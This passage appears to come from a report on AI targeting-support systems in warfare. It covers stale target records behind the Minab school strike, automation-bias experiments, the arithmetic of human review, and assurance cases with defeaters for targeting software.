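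A third explanation is speed. Klare writes that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review AI-derived targets. The Pentagon's investigators found that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Staff could have spent the saved time on checking. The bypassed warnings suggest that they didn't, but that may be because the administration set the deadline and Hegseth cut the staff. To show that Maven itself reduced checking, investigators would need to compare the review time per target with earlier campaigns, or establish that planners without Maven would have chosen a shorter list, and nobody has published either kind of evidence.

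### Could AI have prevented the strike?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. A closer comparison of satellite images, or just an internet search, could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against services such as Google Maps. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the function told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies.

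Such a tool would quite plausibly have found the school, but an analyst had already found it without one in 2019. That finding did not make it into the target record, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders were later unwilling to act on a warning. An alert from the tool might not have been recorded or acted on either.

Military experts told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any anomalies for computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab. Either way, the order of these steps is a weakness, because a reviewer with an outdated file has little reason to suspect an anomaly. To catch such errors, the software would have to examine every target, including those nobody doubts.

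To support the claim that AI could have prevented the strike, testers would have to run a tool on the whole target list, using only data available before 28 February, and count both correct flags and false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian. A tool that flags nine of these and 5% of the other 990 would produce about 59 flags. If each flag took two hours to check, ten analysts could clear them in about 12 hours. But image comparison also detects changes at sites that are still military, and bases change a lot over a decade. If the tool flagged 40% of the genuine military sites, analysts would have about 405 flags to check, which would take 810 hours of work, and hurried commanders would be tempted to ignore them all.

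An enemy can register a fake school at a real barracks, so a public listing is a reason to look at a site again but can't prove on its own that the site is civilian. Testers would also need to show that the flags reach someone with the time and authority to take a site off the target list.

### How one record defeats many checks

A US target passes through many hands, which ought to make a mistake like this very unlikely. But most of the steps start from the same entry. Here is how an outdated listing as a Guard naval facility would affect them:

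| Check | What staff ask | Effect of the outdated entry |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Does the target serve the commander's objectives? | A naval facility fits the plan |
| No-strike list | Is the site on the list of protected places? | No match, unless someone has added the school |
| Legal advice | Is this a military objective? | The lawyer reads about a military building |
| Civilian-harm estimate | How many civilians might be hurt? | The estimator does not expect a classroom |
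| Ranking by software | How important is the target? | The site gets the rank of a naval facility |

The no-strike list should be an independent source, but Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that it was well known to be out of date. He said his office had been working on updating it until Hegseth's cuts stopped the work.

Suppose that each of five checks catches 80% of wrong targets. If the checks are independent, a wrong target gets through all five with a probability of 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. Now let s be the share of wrong targets whose error is in a record that all five checks rely on, so that none of them can catch it. The probability becomes

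P(all five miss) = s + (1 − s) × 0.2^5

If the record that all five checks rely on has a 10% chance of being stale, the chance that a wrong target passes every check is also about 10%, more than 300 times what it would be if the checks were independent. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. A sixth check that used the same record would leave the risk at 10%, while a check against a new satellite image that caught 80% of the stale records would cut it to about 2%. An army that counts its layers of review without asking where each one gets its information will greatly overestimate its protection.

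### Data age as part of the claim

The longer target records go without an update, the more of them become wrong. If 0.5% of listed sites become civilian each year (an invented rate), the share that is wrong after t years without an update is 1 − 0.995^t, or about 1% after two years, 3.4% after seven and 9.5% after twenty. The longer periods are realistic, since target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. At this rate, an army that tolerates at most 1% of wrong entries would have to recheck each site every two years, however accurate its models are.

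A competence claim for a system that recommends targets should therefore include conditions on the data. For planned strikes, it might read:

- Someone has confirmed the current use of each building from imagery less than 30 days old.
- The software has searched a named list of databases, including analysts' notes, for evidence against the target.
- An agency outside the command has vetted the target, and no warning about old data is still open.
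- A named office, rather than the supplier by assumption, is responsible for checking the age of each record.

The 30-day limit is only an example, and dynamic targets would need a much shorter one. The Intercept (2026) quotes a stricter ideal, under which staff corroborate a target with other intelligence and examine it and the civilians nearby "as near real time as possible". These checks take time, but a country that plans the opening day of a war usually picks the date and can allow time for them. At half an hour per site, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours of work, which a team of eight could finish in less than two weeks.

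Testers can measure whether the conditions work. Before an exercise, they could mix records of sites that have changed use with those of genuine targets, tell nobody which records are planted, and count how many of the planted ones reach the strike list. If staff and software together stopped all 60 out of 60 independent planted records, that would support a claim that fewer than 5% get through in similar circumstances.

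## Do the people who approve recommendations catch the errors?

People who review AI recommendations catch some of the errors, but no armed force appears to have published how many. In experiments, people rely on machines too much or too little, depending partly on whether they can check the answer themselves. A review that catches half the errors cuts the share of wrong approvals almost by half, while one that catches a tenth barely changes it. An outsider who knows only that a human approved every target cannot tell which kind of review took place.

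### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a launcher, and errors of omission, such as doing nothing because the software raised no alert. Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and were reassured when it didn't, would have made the second kind of error. Errors of omission are hard to catch at the approval stage because there is nothing on the screen to reject. For the same reason, reviewers can easily miss options that the software never shows a commander, which are the subject of Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026).

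The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice in favour of their own judgement. It often follows a visible mistake. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research showing that a failure increases distrust even of a system that is normally very reliable. An analyst who once saw the software mistake a school bus for a launcher may dismiss later alerts that are correct.

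Aversion to automated systems can also cause deaths. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Reviewers can also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. An analyst who has watched a district for a month knows that lorries gather there every Thursday for the market. A colleague who has spent the month approving and rejecting boxes on a screen may not know this, and so have no reason to question a recommendation to strike a "convoy" on a Thursday. The colleague may miss the error even without trusting the software too much.

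### What people do in experiments

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on how people treat worthless advice. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants did not know this. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

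| | 135 people, in a laboratory | 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants would have done better to ignore the robot, but they couldn't know that because nobody told them whether their answers were right. On average they felt only about 55% sure of their first choice. In the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given their doubts and the robot's apparent ability, they had some reason to listen to it. The experiment is strong evidence that it is dangerous to give people advice without telling them how accurate it is. It is weaker evidence about targeting staff, since Holbrook and colleagues did not recruit soldiers or model real military procedures.

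Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After each of ten timed answers, most participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as knowledge and experience increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most.

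Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. But the curve suggests that people who know a little about AI rely on it most. A short course that shows staff what a system can do, without showing them where it fails, might make them worse reviewers. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that training would change any one person's reliance on AI in this way.

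#### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

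According to the paper, the cadets also rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, about the same as the civilians' 45%. The 44% probably includes cadets who had the right answer from the start and kept it when the AI agreed, which would overstate their aversion to AI advice. The paper bases the figure on 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% is 519). By the same logic, the 8% leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI, so more of the AI's wrong answers got past the cadets than that figure implies.

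The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description. The result shows that future officers respond to claims about testing, so a false or outdated claim could mislead them.

#### Israeli personnel and long-term advisers

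The largest study with military personnel suggests an aversion to AI recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

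This is a useful correction to the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But reviewers who approve fewer strikes on AI advice than on human advice don't necessarily catch the errors. They could reject a fifth of all AI recommendations and still approve most of the wrong ones. Shereshevsky urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

Most of these experiments gave people a short session with a new adviser, whereas real reviewers may use the same system for months. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. About 48% changed their judgement after advice to minimise total deaths (49% with the robot and 48% with the human). The dilemma had no correct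 answer, so the study measures how much the advice influenced cadets, not whether they caught errors. But it gives no sign that working with a machine for months makes people more resistant to its advice.

Reviewers may even get worse at catching errors the longer they use a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one repeatedly restarted the machine while it was delivering overdoses. A reviewer who has approved 500 sound targets in a row could similarly approve the next one out of habit, even if it is a school.

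### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These were two of 11 Patriot launches, according to Breaking Defense. That ratio covers only launches, so it doesn't measure the crews' overall error rate, which would also count the friendly aircraft they correctly left alone.

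Patriot is a weapon system, not decision-support software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that Patriot's radar detects and identifies targets, and that its manufacturer, Raytheon, describes "automated operations" that a human can override. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friend from foe. Established practice also favoured the automated settings. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

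CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares how the Army handles Patriot with how the Navy handles Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently. Their choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into the work. This weakens the case for blaming a bad approval on the person who gave it.

In automatic mode, Patriot fired unless the crew intervened. With a decision-support system, a strike needs someone's approval, which is a much safer default. But a careless design can weaken this safeguard by making it harder to reject a target than to approve it, for example if the screen highlights "approve" and reviewers have to write a justification only when they reject. An army could prevent this by requiring reviewers to give their evidence for approvals too.

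### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that analyses intelligence to flag people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it helped list 37,000 people as potential targets, according to the Belgian research institute GRIP (2025). In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

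The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. *Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War*, published by This is Beirut, reports the army's position that a human operator must validate every strike. That statement and the 20-second figure could both be true, because a 20-second check still counts as validation.

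If the reported figures were right for the whole list, it would contain about 3,700 wrongly listed people. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or a week's work for five people. Checking only whether the target is a man would remove women but none of the wrongly flagged men, however carefully staff did it.

Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post report, write that the early accounts of seconds-long checks were "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commander's threshold matters more than the speed of review. When a commander knowingly sets a threshold that lets through one wrong name in ten, staff who follow the rule will reproduce that error rate. The public evidence does not settle which account is right, so it is unclear whether the remedy is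 to give reviewers more time or to have commanders order a stricter threshold.

### How much a review is worth

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and that reviewers mistakenly reject 5% of the 900 sound ones. They approve 855 sound recommendations, plus whichever wrong ones they miss:

| Errors caught | Wrong approvals | Total approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
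|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 5 of 100 | 95 | 950 | 10% |
| 10 of 100 | 90 | 945 | 9.5% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| 90 of 100 | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

In general, if e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of sound recommendations they reject, then

share of approvals that are wrong = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

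When c equals f, the two factors cancel and the answer is e. Reviewers who reject bad recommendations no more often than good ones shorten the list without improving its quality, even if they reject many.

The formula also shows how many errors reviewers must catch. In this example, they must catch at least 55 of the 100 errors for 95% of approved strikes to be right, and about 92 for 99% to be right. A stricter reviewer may catch more errors by rejecting more of everything, but then more real launchers escape. An army should therefore measure both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct recommendations they reject.

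### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second person might check everything the first approved, with each independently catching half the errors and rejecting 5% of the sound recommendations they saw. In that case, 25 wrong and 812 sound recommendations would remain, and the share of approvals that were wrong would fall from 5.5% to 3%.

But two reviewers who look at the same screen are not independent, just like checks that all rely on one outdated record. In the worst case, the second reviewer catches no further errors but still rejects 5% of the remaining sound targets. Then 50 of 862 approvals are wrong, or 5.8%, which is slightly worse than with one reviewer.

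The second person may also relax on seeing that a colleague has already approved the target. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, a robot endorsed participants' answers at random, and those whose answers it endorsed became about 16 percentage points more confident. Approval from a colleague who has only read the same screen could have a similar effect.

A better second check gives the reviewer different evidence, such as a new image, the original text of an intercepted message or the civilian records for the address. The reviewer should decide before seeing the software's label or the first reviewer's answer. This takes longer, so an army with few analysts may do better to check a third of the targets this way than to have two people look at the same screen for all of them.

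### Explanations can persuade as well as inform

To help reviewers, developers often propose that the software explain its recommendations. In the Israeli experiments, more information about the AI's reasoning reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

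An explanation that makes people approve more recommendations can help them find real targets and still do harm. Suppose staff review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the explanation raises approval of the sound ones from 80% to 95% and of the wrong ones from 40% to 70% (invented figures). Staff then approve 135 more sound recommendations but also 30 more wrong ones, and the share of approvals that are wrong rises from 5.3% to 7.6%. Researchers who measure only trust or approval rates would call the explanation a success.

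A sentence such as "the building matches a known naval facility" is persuasive but gives a reviewer almost nothing to check, because it may just repeat an old database entry. A reviewer would get more use from the date of the latest image, the origin of each report and the strongest evidence against the target. Kahn and colleagues note that the designs that best counter automation bias prompt users to verify the output independently. Holbrook and colleagues point to a study of meal planning in which people relied less on flawed AI advice when they had to think first or ask for the advice. Nobody has shown that these steps work equally well in a command post, but that would be easy to test.

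### How to measure a review

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors, as suggested above for stale target records. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If reviewers catch 30 of 60 independent planted errors, their catch rate is about 50%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 points.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all crude mislabels, the test won't show whether reviewers catch stale records. They also have to be rare, since reviewers who expect an error in every ten cases will be more alert than usual. Most of this testing should happen in exercises. In live operations, a separate safeguard must stop planted targets from reaching a weapon, and the extra workload must not delay real decisions.

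Rejection rates are easier to collect but less informative. In the example above, reviewers who catch half the errors reject 9.5% of all recommendations, and those who catch a tenth reject 5.5%. Someone who rejects 10% at random has a higher rejection rate than either group but doesn't make the approved list more accurate. Written reasons help to distinguish these cases because they show whether the reviewer found an error ("the vehicle is a bus") or rejected the recommendation for another reason ("low priority today"). A rejection rate near zero is still a warning sign if testing has shown that one recommendation in ten is wrong.

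Time per decision can prove that a check did not happen. If opening the original imagery takes two minutes, a reviewer who approves a target in 20 seconds has not opened it. A long decision time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did check, because they may have been doing something else. These measures all depend on the system recording what reviewers did.

Time also limits volume. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven let a US unit with only 20 people match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. But if 20 people had to review 1,000 targets a day in eight-hour shifts and did nothing else, they would have under ten minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, their limit is

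20 reviewers × 480 minutes / 15 minutes = 640 targets a day

An army that wants to approve more than that needs more reviewers or a faster check that testers have shown to be just as good. Otherwise staff will meet the target by checking less. The software could enforce the limit by holding back new recommendations when the queue grows too long, with an exception for imminent attacks.

### Competent operators and commanders

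Test results apply to a particular combination of software and people, so changing the people can invalidate them. A unit that catches 70% of errors after a year's training may be replaced by one that catches 20%. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that an operator's presence ensures human oversight. They also point out that operators need a defined baseline of the system's performance to judge how much to rely on it.

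Operators should therefore qualify by reviewing realistic cases at the expected wartime pace. An examiner would record how many errors they catch, how many sound recommendations they reject and whether they recognise a case outside the operating envelope. A written test on how neural networks work would be a poor substitute. The West Point cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues can't prove that training caused them. Before the timed rounds began, the cadets already got 77% of the practice identifications right, compared with 52% for the civilians, although practice scores did not explain the gap in results in the statistical model.

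Attitude surveys don't measure whether approvers catch errors either. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that US service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power. An officer who expresses doubts in a survey may still approve recommendations without checking them when tired.

Commanders need a different qualification, because they rarely inspect the image themselves. They should know how often their own staff catch errors, the conditions in which the software fails and what a reviewer can see. They also need to recognise when their orders make review impossible. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures which tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even if no individual operator is biased. A commander who demands 1,000 approvals a day from a team that can check 640 has created such a procedure,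 perhaps without realising it, because the team must approve at least 360 recommendations unchecked.

### Compared with unaided staff

Reviewers who miss many of an AI's errors may still do better than staff working without AI. If 12% of unaided staff's approvals were wrong, using AI with the weakest useful review in the table would lower that to 9.5%. It would then be unreasonable to reject the tool because reviewers miss some errors.

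But AI also changes how many targets staff approve. Suppose the unaided staff approve 100 targets in the time the aided staff approve 945. The aided staff are more accurate, but they make 90 wrong approvals while the unaided staff make 12. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 a day, about 180 times as many. He and Yuval Shany argue that limited capacity has helped restrain destruction in war, because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.

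Supporters of AI can argue that in some campaigns more strikes may end the war sooner or destroy launchers before they fire, but this has to be shown separately from accuracy. A trial that compares teams with and without AI should therefore report the number and percentage of approvals that were wrong, and how many of the extra lawful targets the commander needed to strike.

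## How does an assurance case justify relying on a recommendation?

An assurance case justifies relying on a recommendation if it uses evidence about the software and its users to support a narrow claim about what they can do together, and if someone has searched thoroughly for reasons the claim might be false. A good test result or a high rate of errors caught by reviewers is not enough, because each covers one part of the work under one set of conditions. The case has to show that the parts work together and that the conditions match those of the campaign.

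### Claims, evidence and argument

Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into three elements. Claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use. Evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence from a test to a claim about the system in the field. Suppose an army claims that its software finds nine in ten launchers, and the software found 92 out of 100 in a test. In its argument, the army still has to show that those 100 launchers resemble the ones the enemy will use. Richard and colleagues worry most about weak arguments, because a claim and a thick test report can look like assurance even if nobody has examined whether the test results support the claim.

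Assurance cases come from safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, date the method to the 1970s, when engineers began to write an explicit argument for how a system's design, checks and tests combined to make it safe. In the 1990s they started to lay the argument out as a tree, with one main claim at the top, subclaims below it and evidence at the bottom. Two notations from that period, Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence, are still in use. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which is British Ministry of Defence guidance, says that almost all highly complex industries are now regulated in this way. It quotes a defence standard that requires a compelling case that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment", so a case that a targeting tool is safe in general would not be enough.

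Each step in the tree should be tight enough that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a test was sound. Its subclaims are that the answer key was right, the testers followed a proper procedure, and the software they tested is the software in use. These are enough only if nothing else could have spoiled the test, so the team has to add that as a further claim and support it. Writing that claim down makes people ask what else could have gone wrong.

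### The six stages of AMLAS

These notations leave open what a team should argue about a machine-learning model. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, supplies much of that content. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, and each ends with a template argument that the team completes with its own evidence. For software that picks out missile launchers, the stages would look like this:

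1. **Scoping.** The team starts from the harm, such as a farm lorry on a target list, and decides how much of the job of preventing it falls to the model. Reviewers or a second sensor can take on some of it, but the team has to allow for automation bias.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns "don't list farm lorries" into quantities that testers can measure, both in normal conditions and when conditions vary. Some errors matter more than others. In the York example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30.
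3. **Data.** The team collects separate data for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. The people who assemble the verification data try to break the model, and the developers never see that data.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the hidden data. They may also use mathematical proof for some properties.
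6. **Deployment.** The team connects the model to the real sensors and screens, tests the whole in realistic scenarios, and sets up monitoring of the assumptions behind the earlier stages. A self-driving car tested only in daylight, for example, should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it fades.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. To illustrate the third stage, Hawkins and colleagues imagine a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign that has to work at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most teams can't cover every combination, but want them to identify the gaps and explain why they don't matter. A full AMLAS process produces 34 items of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through an example for the pedestrian detector in an emergency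 braking system.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as given, so an army must first decide how many wrongly listed lorries it will tolerate. The method covers only the machine-learning component. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed, which describes an image classifier much better than a language model that summarises reports. An army could have completed all six stages for every classifier in Maven and still have struck the school in Minab, because the known error was in a database record. The assurance case for the whole system must also cover the records, the screen and the staff.

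### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their revision of the older methods. They compare this search to the search for hazards in safety engineering and want teams to record each defeater and what they did about it.

There are two kinds of defeater, or reason to doubt an assurance case. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim. For example, if the tests used last year's version of the software, the results may be accurate but give the commander little evidence about this year's version. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a report from another unit that the software keeps wrongly flagging cement mixers.

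The team can show that a defeater is mistaken, or change the system or the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. If neither works, the defeater remains as a residual doubt, which someone has to accept knowingly before anyone uses the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that a case fails to establish its top claim if it leaves a significant doubt that nobody can remove or reduce. The paper examines a published case for preventing the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. One claim in that case, that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, had a defeater, and the case's writers did not say whether they would deal with it or accept it as a doubt.

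Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether each piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they describe compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for uninformative evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that analysts notice a warning on the screen. If 90% of good designs and 80% of bad ones would get a favourable opinion survey, the weight of that survey is 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06, so a team could collect many such surveys and learn almost nothing about the screen. If 90% of good designs but only 10% of bad ones would pass a drill in which analysts have to act on the warning, the weight of a pass is 0.8. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby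 usually prefer ratings such as "low" and "high".

### A worked case

Suppose an army wants to use a tool that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers and puts them on a list of candidate targets. The top claim is:

*On the southern plain, in clear daylight, with images less than 24 hours old from two named satellites, version 3.1 of the tool and a trained review team produce a list on which at least four vehicles in five are missile launchers. Staff use the list only to decide which vehicles to investigate further.*

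This is one use, one region and one set of sensors. The claim rests on five subclaims, all invented for illustration:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | If the defeater stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the test images match the plain and its vehicles | A log of where each image came from; a second team's check of 500 labels | All the launchers in the test were uncamouflaged replicas | The claim covers only uncamouflaged launchers, and a search that finds nothing does not show that an area is empty |
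| **Model:** it flags at least 90% of launchers and at most 1% of other vehicles | An independent test on images the developers never saw | The testers used version 3.0 | The unit goes back to version 3.0, or waits for a new test |
| **Display:** analysts see each image's age and any warning that conditions are unsuitable | A drill in which analysts had to act on warnings | The warnings disappear when staff copy an entry into a briefing slide | Staff brief commanders from the live screen only |
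| **Reviewers:** they reject at least 80% of false entries and at most 5% of real ones | An exercise with planted errors | The exercise allowed five minutes per entry, but the wartime plan allows one | A limit of 12 entries per reviewer per hour, or a new exercise at the faster pace |
| **Monitoring:** the unit notices within a day if conditions no longer match the claim | A drill in which testers fed in images of dust storms | Nobody tracks how common launchers are | Permission ends after a week unless staff check a sample of entries by drone |

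The subclaims together must establish the top claim, which the team can check with arithmetic. Suppose the plain holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The model flags 90 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. The reviewers reject 80% of the flagged non-launchers and 5% of the flagged launchers, which leaves about 86 launchers and 20 other vehicles. Launchers make up 81% of the final list, about one percentage point more than the top claim requires.

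Because the margin is so small, one unresolved defeater can be enough to defeat the claim. If reviewers working at one minute per entry catch only half of the false entries, the share of launchers on the list falls to 63%, even though the model is as good as before. If instead launchers became rarer, at one vehicle in 500 rather than one in 100, they would make up only 46% of the list. The army could respond by making a weaker claim, since a list that is right six times in ten may still be worth investigating.

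The case also needs a claim that these five subclaims cover every way the top claim could fail. A different team could test this by writing what Bloomfield and Rushby call a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. It might point out that nothing stops a hurried planner from copying the list straight into a strike plan. None of the five subclaims covers that, so the case needs a sixth stating that the targeting software marks each entry as unconfirmed until someone has identified the vehicle with another source. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed, but a team that knows too little about the original argument may produce irrelevant ones.

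### How sure can anyone be of the case itself?

An assessor who has read the whole case will still have some doubt about the top claim and may want to quantify it. One option is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which "4|5" means that the team has resolved four of five defeaters. The notation does not specify how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. A team could also raise the score to 49 out of 50 by adding and resolving 45 trivial defeaters, while leaving a serious one open.

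The other option is to give each subclaim a probability and combine them. If the subclaims are independent and together guarantee the top claim, the assessor can multiply their probabilities. Five subclaims at 95% each then give 0.95^5, or about 77%, so a case that is strong in every part can still leave almost one chance in four that at least one subclaim is false. If the subclaims might not be independent, the assessor can instead add up the doubt in each one. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 75%.

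Multiplying the probabilities of subclaims that share an assumption can give a result that is too high or too low. Suppose assessors give each of the five subclaims 99%, but take for granted that intelligence reports describe the enemy's launchers correctly. The product is 95%. If there is only an 80% chance that the reports are right, and the top claim fails when they are wrong, its true probability is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Suppose instead that the assessors did include this doubt, and that it is the only reason they gave each subclaim 95% rather than 100%. The subclaims are then either all true or all false, so the top claim's probability is 95%, and the product, 77%, is too low.

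Multiplying the doubts about two tests of the same claim is risky if both tests used the same wrongly built replicas, just as it is when several checks rely on one outdated record. The remedy is to move the shared assumption out of the subclaims and into a separate claim with its own evidence. In this example, an intelligence agency would have to support its description of the launcher before anyone used the other figures.

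More sophisticated mathematics has not solved the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a case. The reviewers got implausible results from every proposal by changing its original examples. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic", and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites work arguing that no single measurement can capture it. Numbers are still useful for finding the weakest part of a case, because an assessor can vary them and see which subclaim changes the result most. But telling commanders that a tool is "87% assured" would repeat the fault of showing an unexplained 87% beside a target, and they would learn more from the list of open doubts.

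### More rigour where errors cost more

It would be wasteful to require the same evidence for pointing a camera as for confirming a target. Safety standards already use graded requirements, such as "safety integrity levels" from 1 to 4. In AMLAS, the more critical the model, the more independent its verification should be. For a less critical model, the verifiers might use different data from the developers, while for a highly critical one they might belong to a different team or organisation.

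For the launcher tool, the grading could look like this (the levels are invented):

| Use of the output | Test data | Who verifies the model | Who searches for defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing a drone camera | Images held back from the original collection | Colleagues of the developers | The same colleagues |
| Nominating a vehicle | New images from the region | A separate team | An assessor outside the project |
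| Confirming identity before a strike | New images, plus live trials with camouflage and decoys | A separate organisation | A second team that writes a countercase |

Bloomfield and Rushby warn against saving effort by dropping subclaims, since the rest would no longer guarantee the top claim. An army can ask for less evidence or make a weaker claim instead. An assessor who is 90% confident that four in five entries are launchers might be 99% confident that at least half are, and half may be enough for nomination. Evidence that is easier to gather can also create new work. A team that replaces automatic analysis of the software with inspection by engineers has to show that the engineers are good at finding faults.

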